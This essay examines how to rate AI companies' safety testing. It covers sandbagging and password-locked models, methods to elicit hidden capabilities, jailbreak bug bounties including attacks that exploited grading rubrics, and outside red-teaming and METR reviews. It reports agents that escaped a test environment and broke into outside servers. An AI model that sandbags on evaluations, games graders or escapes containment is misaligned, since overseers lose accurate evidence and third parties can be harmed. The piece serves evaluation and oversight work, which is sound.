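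More tokens will not help if the model is holding back, or "sandbagging". *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) separates sandbagging that developers deliberately build into a model, usually for research, from sandbagging that arises from goals the model has learned. Taylor and colleagues add that developers might cause it by accident. For example, an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may only hide it, and training a model to stop refusing may remove the open refusals but leave hidden underperformance.

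A model that sandbags only on tests has to recognise them. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, built a small example by rewarding a model for wrong answers when the prompt indicated an evaluation and for right answers otherwise. They varied the wording of this cue during training and used new wording afterwards, so that the model had to respond to the idea of a test and not to a particular phrase. It got 85% of questions right without the cue and 4% with it. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would score far higher than 4%, so the model must have known the right answers to avoid them so consistently, though a more careful sandbagger would aim for a believable score.

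A model that recognises a capability test still gets a fair score if it performs at full ability. Evaluation awareness distorts safeguard tests more easily, since a model that refuses more often when it detects signs of red-teaming will look safer than it is. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can behave differently under evaluation and can imitate weaker models. In contrived settings, some have deliberately underperformed without being instructed to. This evidence doesn't establish that a company's model has hidden a dangerous ability in a real pre-release test, but raters can't dismiss the possibility.

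To find out whether testers would notice a model's hidden ability, researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know. Since 2024 they have often used password-locked models, which they train to do badly unless the prompt contains a particular string. Supplying the password reveals the true ability, so researchers can check whether a detection method worked.

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, turned this into a contest. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, each a Llama model with 70 billion parameters trained to imitate one with 8 billion. One, Cedar, held back on many kinds of task, and the other, Oak, only on hacking challenges. The other three models were honest, though two had odd habits such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. A second team then had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models'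 internal activity.

The team judged one model out of five correctly. It was over 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and it recommended only Cedar for release. One of the honest models was a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, padded with layers that did nothing to make it look bigger. The team expected more from a model of that apparent size and mistook its ordinary failures for deception. A rater who treats a surprisingly low score as a sign of cheating could make the same mistake.

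The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on one correct answer restored its full ability, and the team identified it as underperforming. But the team still judged only two models correctly overall. It ran out of time before trying the method on the hacking challenges, where later analysis showed that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

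The contest is limited evidence about real models. The sandbaggers had learned their behaviour directly, so they never had to reason about it in writing, and such reasoning would have made them easier to catch. But password locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model develops for itself. The contest can't give a reliable detection rate, because it had only one team and ten models, five of them from a practice round.

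Newer methods edit a model's internal activity instead of retraining the model. Le and colleagues recorded a model's activity when it answered honestly and when it held back, found the direction in which the two differed, and set the activity along that direction to the value it had during honest answers. This restored 94% to 101% of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models, and about 99% in the model that failed when it saw a test cue. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) edited a single layer and restored the full ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

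These recovery rates are impressive, but the same three researchers produced both sets, using models with at most 32 billion parameters. The method needs some examples of the suspect model behaving honestly, and an auditor may not have any. A direction learned from one kind of sandbagging did not work on another. The method also failed completely on models altered by circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Developers use circuit breaking as a safeguard, so the method may fail on the subjects where it is most needed.

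In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5 when the model was close to release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated reading of the model's reasoning helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. METR also found many cases of cheating this way. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the evaluation made METR more confident. This evidence is reasonable, but it depends on the model writing down what it is doing and on the company answering truthfully.

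### Can raters correct for weak testing?

One proposal is to match the testers' effort to that of realistic attackers. AISI's protocol considers what attackers with different skills, knowledge and computing resources could get out of a model, and the EU Code makes the abilities of relevant attackers a minimum standard. This rules out the cheapest tests, because almost any attacker can afford $10 an attempt. Openly published models also need the toughest testing, since anybody can fine-tune them. Users of a closed model can't fine-tune it unless the company sells that service, but someone who stole its files could. Open models will also still be in circulation as prices fall, so an attack that only a government could afford today may be ordinary in a few years.

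McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish a curve of success against effort instead of a single score. This would largely fix the comparison between companies A and B. Company B's records show how many tokens each successful attempt used, so it could work out its score at 2 million tokens without rerunning any tests, and the rater would see that the two models scored the same at that level. The curve would also show whether the testers stopped too soon. On AISI's hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even AISI's scores are lower limits. But a flat curve may not show a model's full ability, because a model like Cedar, which imitates a weaker one, could level off at the weaker model's score.

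Fine-tuning could expose such a model, and a rater doesn't need to settle whether the model was hiding anything. If a little training raises the score, an attacker who can train the model can get the higher ability, whatever the reason for the lower score. But the testers need a correct solution to train on. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one kind of task brought back Cedar's ability on others, but this didn't work against selective sandbagging such as Oak's. To find a hidden skill in making weapons, testers may therefore have to write out part of the dangerous work themselves. Training can also teach a skill instead of revealing one. Models became nearly unbeatable at noughts and crosses after one demonstration, because their opponent always played the same moves and they could copy the winning game.

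Raters can also grade elicitation, or how well companies bring out their models' abilities, separately from the score. The Future of Life Institute's index has an indicator for elicitation and none for the results, so company A would gain nothing from its 5%. But it is hard to find out what companies did. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes methods for only three of eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). Even OpenAI's report on GPT-5 did not specify which tests had used custom training, scaffolds or special prompts. An elicitation grade is also a process indicator, so a company could earn a good one with a long list of techniques applied badly. The grade works better as a guide to interpreting the score. A low score from a weak test should count as unknown, just as a missing score does.

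The EU Code sets the most demanding written requirements for testing effort. Its signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation and minimise the risk of both weak testing and sandbagging. Evaluation teams should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, access to its internal workings where appropriate, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Four people working eight-hour days would have 640 person-hours in that period, while the auditing contest's second team had 240 and failed. That team lacked time for the tests that would have exposed Oak and cleared the padded Llama, so the extra time could make a real difference.

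The "state of the art" requirement is harder to enforce because the Code lists computing time, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as examples of what to adjust, but sets no amounts. Company A could argue that using 2 million tokens was normal practice when it ran its test. Regulators would have a firmer standard if they asked for a curve of score against testing effort and required companies to keep testing until the curve flattened or the test reached a stated cost.

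### Equal effort and the common tester

Testers can arguably never equalise effort, because the same procedure suits some models better than others. In Starace's tests, scaffolds that separate planning from action helped Anthropic's models most on the harder tasks, while GPT-5.5 did about equally well with all three scaffolds. Preliminary results from METR also suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 does better with one of METR's two standard scaffolds and GPT-5 with the other. Testers who use one scaffold for every model favour whichever model it fits, and if they tune a scaffold for each model, the result depends on how well they tuned it. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and less on the rest.

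Giving every model the same token limit has a similar flaw. Newer models usually gain more from extra tokens, so a low limit most underestimates the models that raters most need to know about. AISI capped its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens because without a cap the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. It accepted scores that were too low so that it could compare them. When AISI recalculated the past year's trend with a limit of 50 million, its estimate of the frontier's rate of progress rose by about 60%.

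A common tester would improve on the present situation, in which each company chooses its own testing effort and has a stake in the result, even if the tester couldn't make effort perfectly equal. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 configurations, in which changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the order of the models stable. METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex also found that a neutral tester's general-purpose tools did about as well as the companies' own. Ordinary measurement error would still be large. METR warned in January 2026 that its time horizons could be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction, and that a gap of 10% or 20% between models means little. The sevenfold difference between AISI's 2 hours and 14 hours is well outside that range, and a shared token limit would remove it.

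The tester could run each model twice, once with a standard scaffold and once with the scaffold its developer sells, and count the higher score. The developer has tuned its product for commercial reasons, so it can't easily lower the second score without making the product worse.

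## Bug bounties as a measure of safety

A company that runs a bug bounty doesn't control how much testing it gets. Outsiders decide whether to take part and how hard to try, and most of them earn nothing unless they find a flaw. If a bounty turns up few jailbreaks, the safeguards may be good, or few skilled people may have looked.

### How a company runs one

According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the company's current programme pays only for universal jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats despite its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations with the model. People apply through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They then get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live safeguards, and a confidential set of harmful questions to try to make it answer.

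Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale and at its sole discretion. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they may not describe a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

All these terms affect the results. For instance, free access lets people try more often, and a secret rubric makes them less sure that a working jailbreak will earn anything.

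### What the nine companies offered

The Future of Life Institute compared the companies' programmes using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Scope | Entry | Top reward | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks in biology | By application | $35,000 | Only with consent |
| OpenAI | One prompt that gets answers to five biology questions | By application or invitation | $25,000, for the first success | Non-disclosure agreement |
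| Google DeepMind | Security flaws and abuse in AI products | Open | $20,000 | Finder chooses when, after giving notice |
| Meta | Privacy and security, such as extracting training data | Open | $30,000 | After Meta has had time to investigate |
| xAI | Ordinary security flaws; model behaviour excluded | Through HackerOne | About $20,000 | After the report is closed |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No public programme found | – | – | – |

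Only Anthropic and OpenAI were paying for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) explicitly exclude them. In its summary, the institute nevertheless praises Meta because its "bug bounties cover catastrophic risk factors", which is hard to reconcile with the institute's own table.

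Even one company's rewards can be hard to compare over time. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same sum for five. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of success on each question would pass a ten-question test 11% of the time and a five-question test 33% of the time.

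The terms have changed again since June. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000, but its announcement included no results from the earlier round. Anthropic opened a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement.

### What a rater could count

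A rater could get four numbers from a bug bounty: how many reports came in, how many jailbreaks the company confirmed, how long the first confirmed jailbreak took, and the lowest reward that attracted one.

The number of reports a bug bounty receives mostly reflects how many people are sending them and, lately, how many are using AI to write them. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how AI-written reports forced the code-hosting company GitHub to reorganise its bounty.

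The number of confirmed jailbreaks is better evidence, but it still depends on the company's rubric and on how many people were looking. Time to first success measures resistance only if it is counted in hours of work, since a week with 300 skilled people is a much harder test than a week with three. The lowest reward that drew a successful attack might indicate the price of an attack, if people with the right skills knew about the offer and wanted the money.

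### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

The best-documented bounty tested a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma, Tong and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 actively participated. Participants had to find a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well on a rubric as answers from a model without safeguards. The top reward was $15,000.

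The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports answered more than six questions, but none answered all ten. Anthropic still paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

This result makes the safeguards look better than they were, because the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A system that refused everything would have a perfect bounty record, so a rater also needs the refusal rate. On the other hand, some of the partial successes were probably less serious than their scores, because the best reports mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they sounded harmless or by eliciting very long answers that earned marks for their length.

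Anthropic then invited the public to try jailbreaking its system in a week-long challenge in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that four participants got through all eight questions, but only in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

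The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. All of them had passed the first question, so the count seems to leave out anyone who failed it.

The safeguards weren't necessarily weaker in the challenge just because participants found one universal jailbreak there and none in the bounty. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a 4,720-hour bounty would find none about 28% of the time. Challenge participants also got immediate feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was good enough, whereas bounty participants usually got feedback once and then one more try. A real attacker would have no grader, and Anthropic could investigate the attacker's account or update the classifiers, which it left unchanged during the challenge.

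The payouts would also mislead a rater, because Anthropic paid out more in the bounty where no one found a universal jailbreak than in the challenge where someone did.

### Findings and effort

A lower count of findings is weak evidence that a model is safer if few people attacked it. Suppose 1,000 skilled people attack company A's model and ten find a jailbreak, while 20 equally skilled people attack company B's model and find nothing. If B's model were as easy to break as A's, each person would have a 1% chance of finding a jailbreak, and there would be an 82% chance that all 20 would find nothing.

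B's model could also be far worse. At the 95% confidence level, its result is compatible with a success rate as high as 14% per person. At that rate, A's 1,000 people would have found about 140 jailbreaks. About 300 people would have to try and fail to jailbreak B's model before a rater could be confident that its rate was below A's 1%.

Counting findings against companies would also favour those that have no bounty.

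Data from Anthropic's later campaigns show the same problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the classifiers by the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" found, defined as attacks that get sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
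| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two-stage system and the single classifier have almost identical rates of findings, although the two-stage system's raw count is more than twice as high. Rates based on so few findings are uncertain. If the production system were no better than the oldest version, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk findings on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the bounty alone doesn't firmly establish it.

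Attempts were not comparable across campaigns either. For the last two versions, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants free access along with sample questions and rubrics. The samples made attempts better informed, but free access may have encouraged casual ones. Some people might also have used the free model for unrelated work, so Cunningham and colleagues counted a user's queries only if the classifiers refused more than 5% of them.

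No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the bounty did, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore not evidence that none exists, and a rater should also look at what commissioned testers found.

Comparisons between companies would be fairer if the same people attacked every company's model for the same prizes. Gray Swan's contests come closer to this than the companies' own bounties. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the relaunched contest offers $300,000 for jailbreaking models from several leading companies. If participants can choose their targets, the organisers would still need to publish how much effort went into attacking each model.

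### Can a reward put a price on an attack?

According to an argument from security economics, rewards can measure the cost of an attack. Suppose a company offers $5,000 for a universal jailbreak and adds $5,000 every month until somebody reports one at $30,000. Nobody claimed the reward at $25,000, so presumably nobody could produce a jailbreak for less than that. The reward at which jailbreaks start to appear is then roughly a lower bound on what an attacker would have to spend. FAR.AI estimated the cost of attacks by running them itself, but a bounty can also draw on methods that no laboratory has thought of.

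The bound has to be lower if a working jailbreak might not earn the reward. OpenAI promised its $25,000 only to the first person to succeed. Someone who thinks a working jailbreak has a 50% chance of being both first and accepted should value the offer at $12,500:

lower bound on cost = unclaimed reward × chance that a working jailbreak earns it

Even this assumes that everyone who could easily find a jailbreak knows about the offer, is allowed to enter and wants the money. Private programmes exclude many capable people, and secrecy requirements deter others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a potential participant in OpenAI's bounty who wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask".

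Legal risk keeps some people from reporting. Trying to get harmful output breaks the companies' usage policies, and the legal protection companies promise security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. A criminal buyer might also pay more than the company does, and a terrorist who found a jailbreak would not want to sell it. In all these cases, a reward can go unclaimed even though some people could break the model for less than that amount.

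Many people also attack models for fun or reputation. Anthropic's challenge paid about $15 per hour, and Anthropic didn't announce prizes until the third day. At $200 an hour, the wage assumed earlier for an expert, the same work would have cost $740,000. So when someone finds a jailbreak for a low reward, that doesn't show that a criminal could hire someone to find one for the same price. But if the finder posts the jailbreak on social media, other attackers can use it for free.

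The size of a bounty shows what one buyer is willing to pay for a flaw, but it is little evidence of whether that kind of flaw is harder to find than another. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI's separate bug bounty programme now pays $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, more than three times its reward for a biological jailbreak.

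Anthropic first offered $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, then raised the reward to $25,000, and now offers $35,000. Those increases would be good evidence of stronger safeguards only if Anthropic reported how many people tried at each amount and whether anyone succeeded.

### The case for shared reporting rules

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that most companies have no suitable channel for people to report jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI have channels for jailbreaks involving the most dangerous weapons, but applicants must be accepted and sign agreements that can silence them indefinitely. The companies also grade the findings themselves using unpublished rubrics, and they have a reason to understate how serious a jailbreak is.

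In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon. He used the email address that the company's bounty page gives for model issues, and got only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore reports partly because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them.

Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so both have a stake in this issue. They accept that some secrecy is necessary, because attackers could use a published jailbreak before the company fixes it. Google instead objects that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers to collect complaints through buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using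 a few examples. They also found that Google's buttons give users no way to describe how a jailbreak works.

They want companies to publish their rubrics, accept reports all year and let finders describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set waiting period has passed. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade every report, warn all the affected companies and publish how frequent and severe each model's jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix. It would resemble the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988.

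With a clearinghouse, an outsider would decide which jailbreaks were severe, using the same standard for every company. Time to fix would be especially useful to raters because it depends less on how many people were looking than the number of findings does. The clearinghouse could also try each jailbreak on every company's models. Jailbreaks work best on the model their finder was attacking, so the fairest comparison would take jailbreaks found on one company's model and compare how often they work on two other companies' models.

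Anthropic has proposed a draft of a common severity scale that grades cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The scale makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but a rater would have to adapt it. A jailbreak gets the lowest score for ease of discovery if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so a company could get milder grades by imposing more secrecy. The grade can also fall without any fix, because it depends on what other tools can do at the time.

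Barton-Cooper and Gleave's list of statistics leaves out how much effort went into finding jailbreaks. If the clearinghouse published only the frequency of jailbreaks, the most heavily attacked model could look the least safe. Raters would also need to know how many people tried to break each model, successfully or not, how experienced they were and how many hours they spent. Companies could supply much of this from their usage logs, as Anthropic did for the bounty on its prototype classifiers.

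## Red-team results from outside testers

A company that commissions outsiders to attack its model knows who took part and how long they worked, which it often doesn't know with an open bounty. But the company also chooses the testers and decides what they can see and, often, what they can publish.

### How an engagement runs

OpenAI described the outside testing of GPT-5.5 in its response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute. The testers signed an agreement, then received early versions of the model and later the release candidates. They ran attacks and evaluations and reported their findings to OpenAI. A non-disclosure agreement covered everything they learned before the release, so they needed OpenAI's approval to publish it. OpenAI put excerpts and summaries of their findings in its system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, and made the final decision on what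 to include.

Outside test results depend partly on the scope set in the contract. A team hired to test hacking skills won't report a weakness in biology. Some testers also turn work down. METR did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity, so the missing METR result is not evidence about the model.

A company that gives outside testers more access can look worse than a secretive one. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. Testers with this access will find more weaknesses than equally good testers who have only a chat window.

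After the attack, the testers decide which failures to report, the company may ask for changes, and the results are filtered again at publication. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) ran a contest with the UK institute in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break rules. It ranked 22 models by the share of chats that ended in a break, from 1.47% for the most robust to 6.49% for the least. Seven models stayed anonymous at their developers' request, and all of them placed between ninth and eighteenth. If anonymity were unrelated to rank, the chance that none of them would place in the top eight would be 2%. The developers may have wanted anonymity for reasons unrelated to their results, such as not wanting to reveal an unreleased model. Either way, someone using only the named results would miss nearly a third of the models.

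### Proof, rates and judgments

An outside team can produce three different kinds of result: proof that a failure exists, a measured failure rate, or a judgment on the developer's argument that its model is safe.

In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during three cybersecurity evaluations. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth break-in in a set that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. An outside partner had built all four evaluations, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Even one of these cases would prove that the containment failed, but dividing four by 481 million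 would not give a meaningful rate, because most of those transcripts came from work where a break-in was never likely.

A measured rate, such as Gray Swan's 1.47%, can support a comparison if the testers used the same goals, judge and attempts for every model.

The third product is a review of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. The reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A reviewer can find the argument inadequate and still think the conclusion is probably true, so a single grade for the safety case would not show both judgments.

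### Who tested, for how long and on what terms

Of the five companies that answered the survey, Z.ai had commissioned no outside tests before release. The table shows the other four companies' answers, with a dash where a company did not answer.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers named | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | UK AI Security Institute | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others |
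| Deepest access | Helpful-only model | Model with safety filters off | – | Helpful-only model |
| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | – | – |
| Payment | Free model use for all; financial ties to some | Pays testers, whatever they conclude | – | – |
| Publication | Company approval needed for results from before release | Company's own summary only | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction | – |

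The longest outside testing engagements at OpenAI and Google DeepMind lasted three weeks, or 15 working days, which is short of the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice suggests. OpenAI also said the outside tests finished only after its own staff were using the model widely, so the tests came too late to prevent harm from that internal use.

Google DeepMind's testers had weaker access than OpenAI's. Google DeepMind turned off the model's filters but left in its refusal training, which can lower its capability scores.

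The testers may not have examined the same version that the public received. Google said it had described its late changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in its explanatory note it called them very minor and admitted that the model card summary did not mention them.

Payment is harder to interpret. OpenAI listed only METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it, which implies that some of the specialist firms do. Google argues that testers deserve fair pay and says that its payments never depend on their conclusions. That rules out paying for a favorable conclusion, but a firm that hopes for another contract may still soften its report. Control over publication probably matters more than payment. Testers who can publish freely have a reputation to protect, even if they are paid. When readers see only a company's summary, they can't tell what the testers found, whether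 or not the company paid them.

The Future of Life Institute also looked for independent reviews of the nine companies' internal safety evaluations and found none. METR had by then reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, starting with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In those reviews, however, METR assessed Anthropic's argument rather than whether the company had run its tests properly.

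### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's second full risk report, published in August 2026, covers February to July. One section assesses misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own while doing important work. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

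Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on eight claims. One, about ability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they can use covertly. Others are about the models' aims, for example that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Still others are about protection, for example that monitoring would probably stop a misaligned model before it caused a catastrophe. Any of these three lines of defence could keep the risk low if the other two failed.

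In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that Anthropic was probably right about the risk being low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

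That last doubt makes Anthropic's own finding of low risk much weaker evidence. Suppose its methods would produce this finding 95% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. The finding would then raise the odds that the risk is low by a factor of only about 1.6.

A rater who recorded the review as "METR agrees that risk is low" would give Anthropic credit for its models' limited capabilities. The verdict would also go out of date quickly, because a more capable model could remove the main reason for it without any change in Anthropic's safeguards.

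Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But their review could not have revealed problems that Anthropic didn't know about. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that it had previously missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, and it raised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Someone reviewing only the text of the February report would have missed the gap too.

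Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. This is reassuring about this review, but under the same terms Anthropic could have blocked a harsher one without the public knowing.

### What Anthropic withheld in November

The terms changed that autumn, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six evaluators moved into Anthropic and that the company can't veto what they publish. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

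In November, METR published its first large assessment from inside Anthropic, which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on computing, staffing and test scores. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

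METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on the main index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, and other reasonable analyses of those scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR had deep access but still had to choose between analyses, and a different team could have chosen differently.

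Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible reason, and in this case arguably a safety reason as well. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

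The private evidence gave a different picture from the public statement. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher true figure considered plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was consistent with that number, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to a factor of two.

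The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR had been harsher about Anthropic's previous report, published in February. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Anthropic then supplied the survey questions, some internal monitoring results and an internal review for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). A poor verdict on a safety case can therefore mean that the evidence doesn't exist, or only that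 the company hasn't shared it yet.

### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

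METR's reviews are some evidence that it isn't captured, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call Anthropic's report "far from adequate". Still, METR agreed with Anthropic each time on the main question of whether the risk was low, and a sympathetic reviewer could do that while criticising the details. A second team with no ties to either organisation could settle this if Anthropic gave it the same evidence, but reading METR's reviews more closely won't.

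Gyges is right that companies can revoke an outside evaluator's access, which limits what a rating can assume. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisors after a bad report. If a company ended an evaluator's access, a rater should treat that as a finding in itself.

### Evaluators depend on what staff tell them

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

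OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired give different reasons for the dismissals, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' open letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

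Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can ask an employee to help an evaluator, and the employee can then share too much. The public evidence doesn't show whether that happened.

The firings may affect later evaluations regardless of who is right. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Staff who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, so the evaluator will find fewer problems and the company could look safer. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on about fifteen staff interviews, so more cautious employees would affect a major source of evidence. Raters could ask each company for its written rules on what staff may share with evaluators, and whether evaluators can interview staff without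 a manager present.

### Turning findings into a rating

A severity scale is the most obvious way to make written findings comparable. In its June progress report, METR (2026) rates incidents on one scale for overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and another for deceptiveness. Separate scales are sensible because an agent that openly breaks out of its test environment needs a different remedy from one that lies about a small task.

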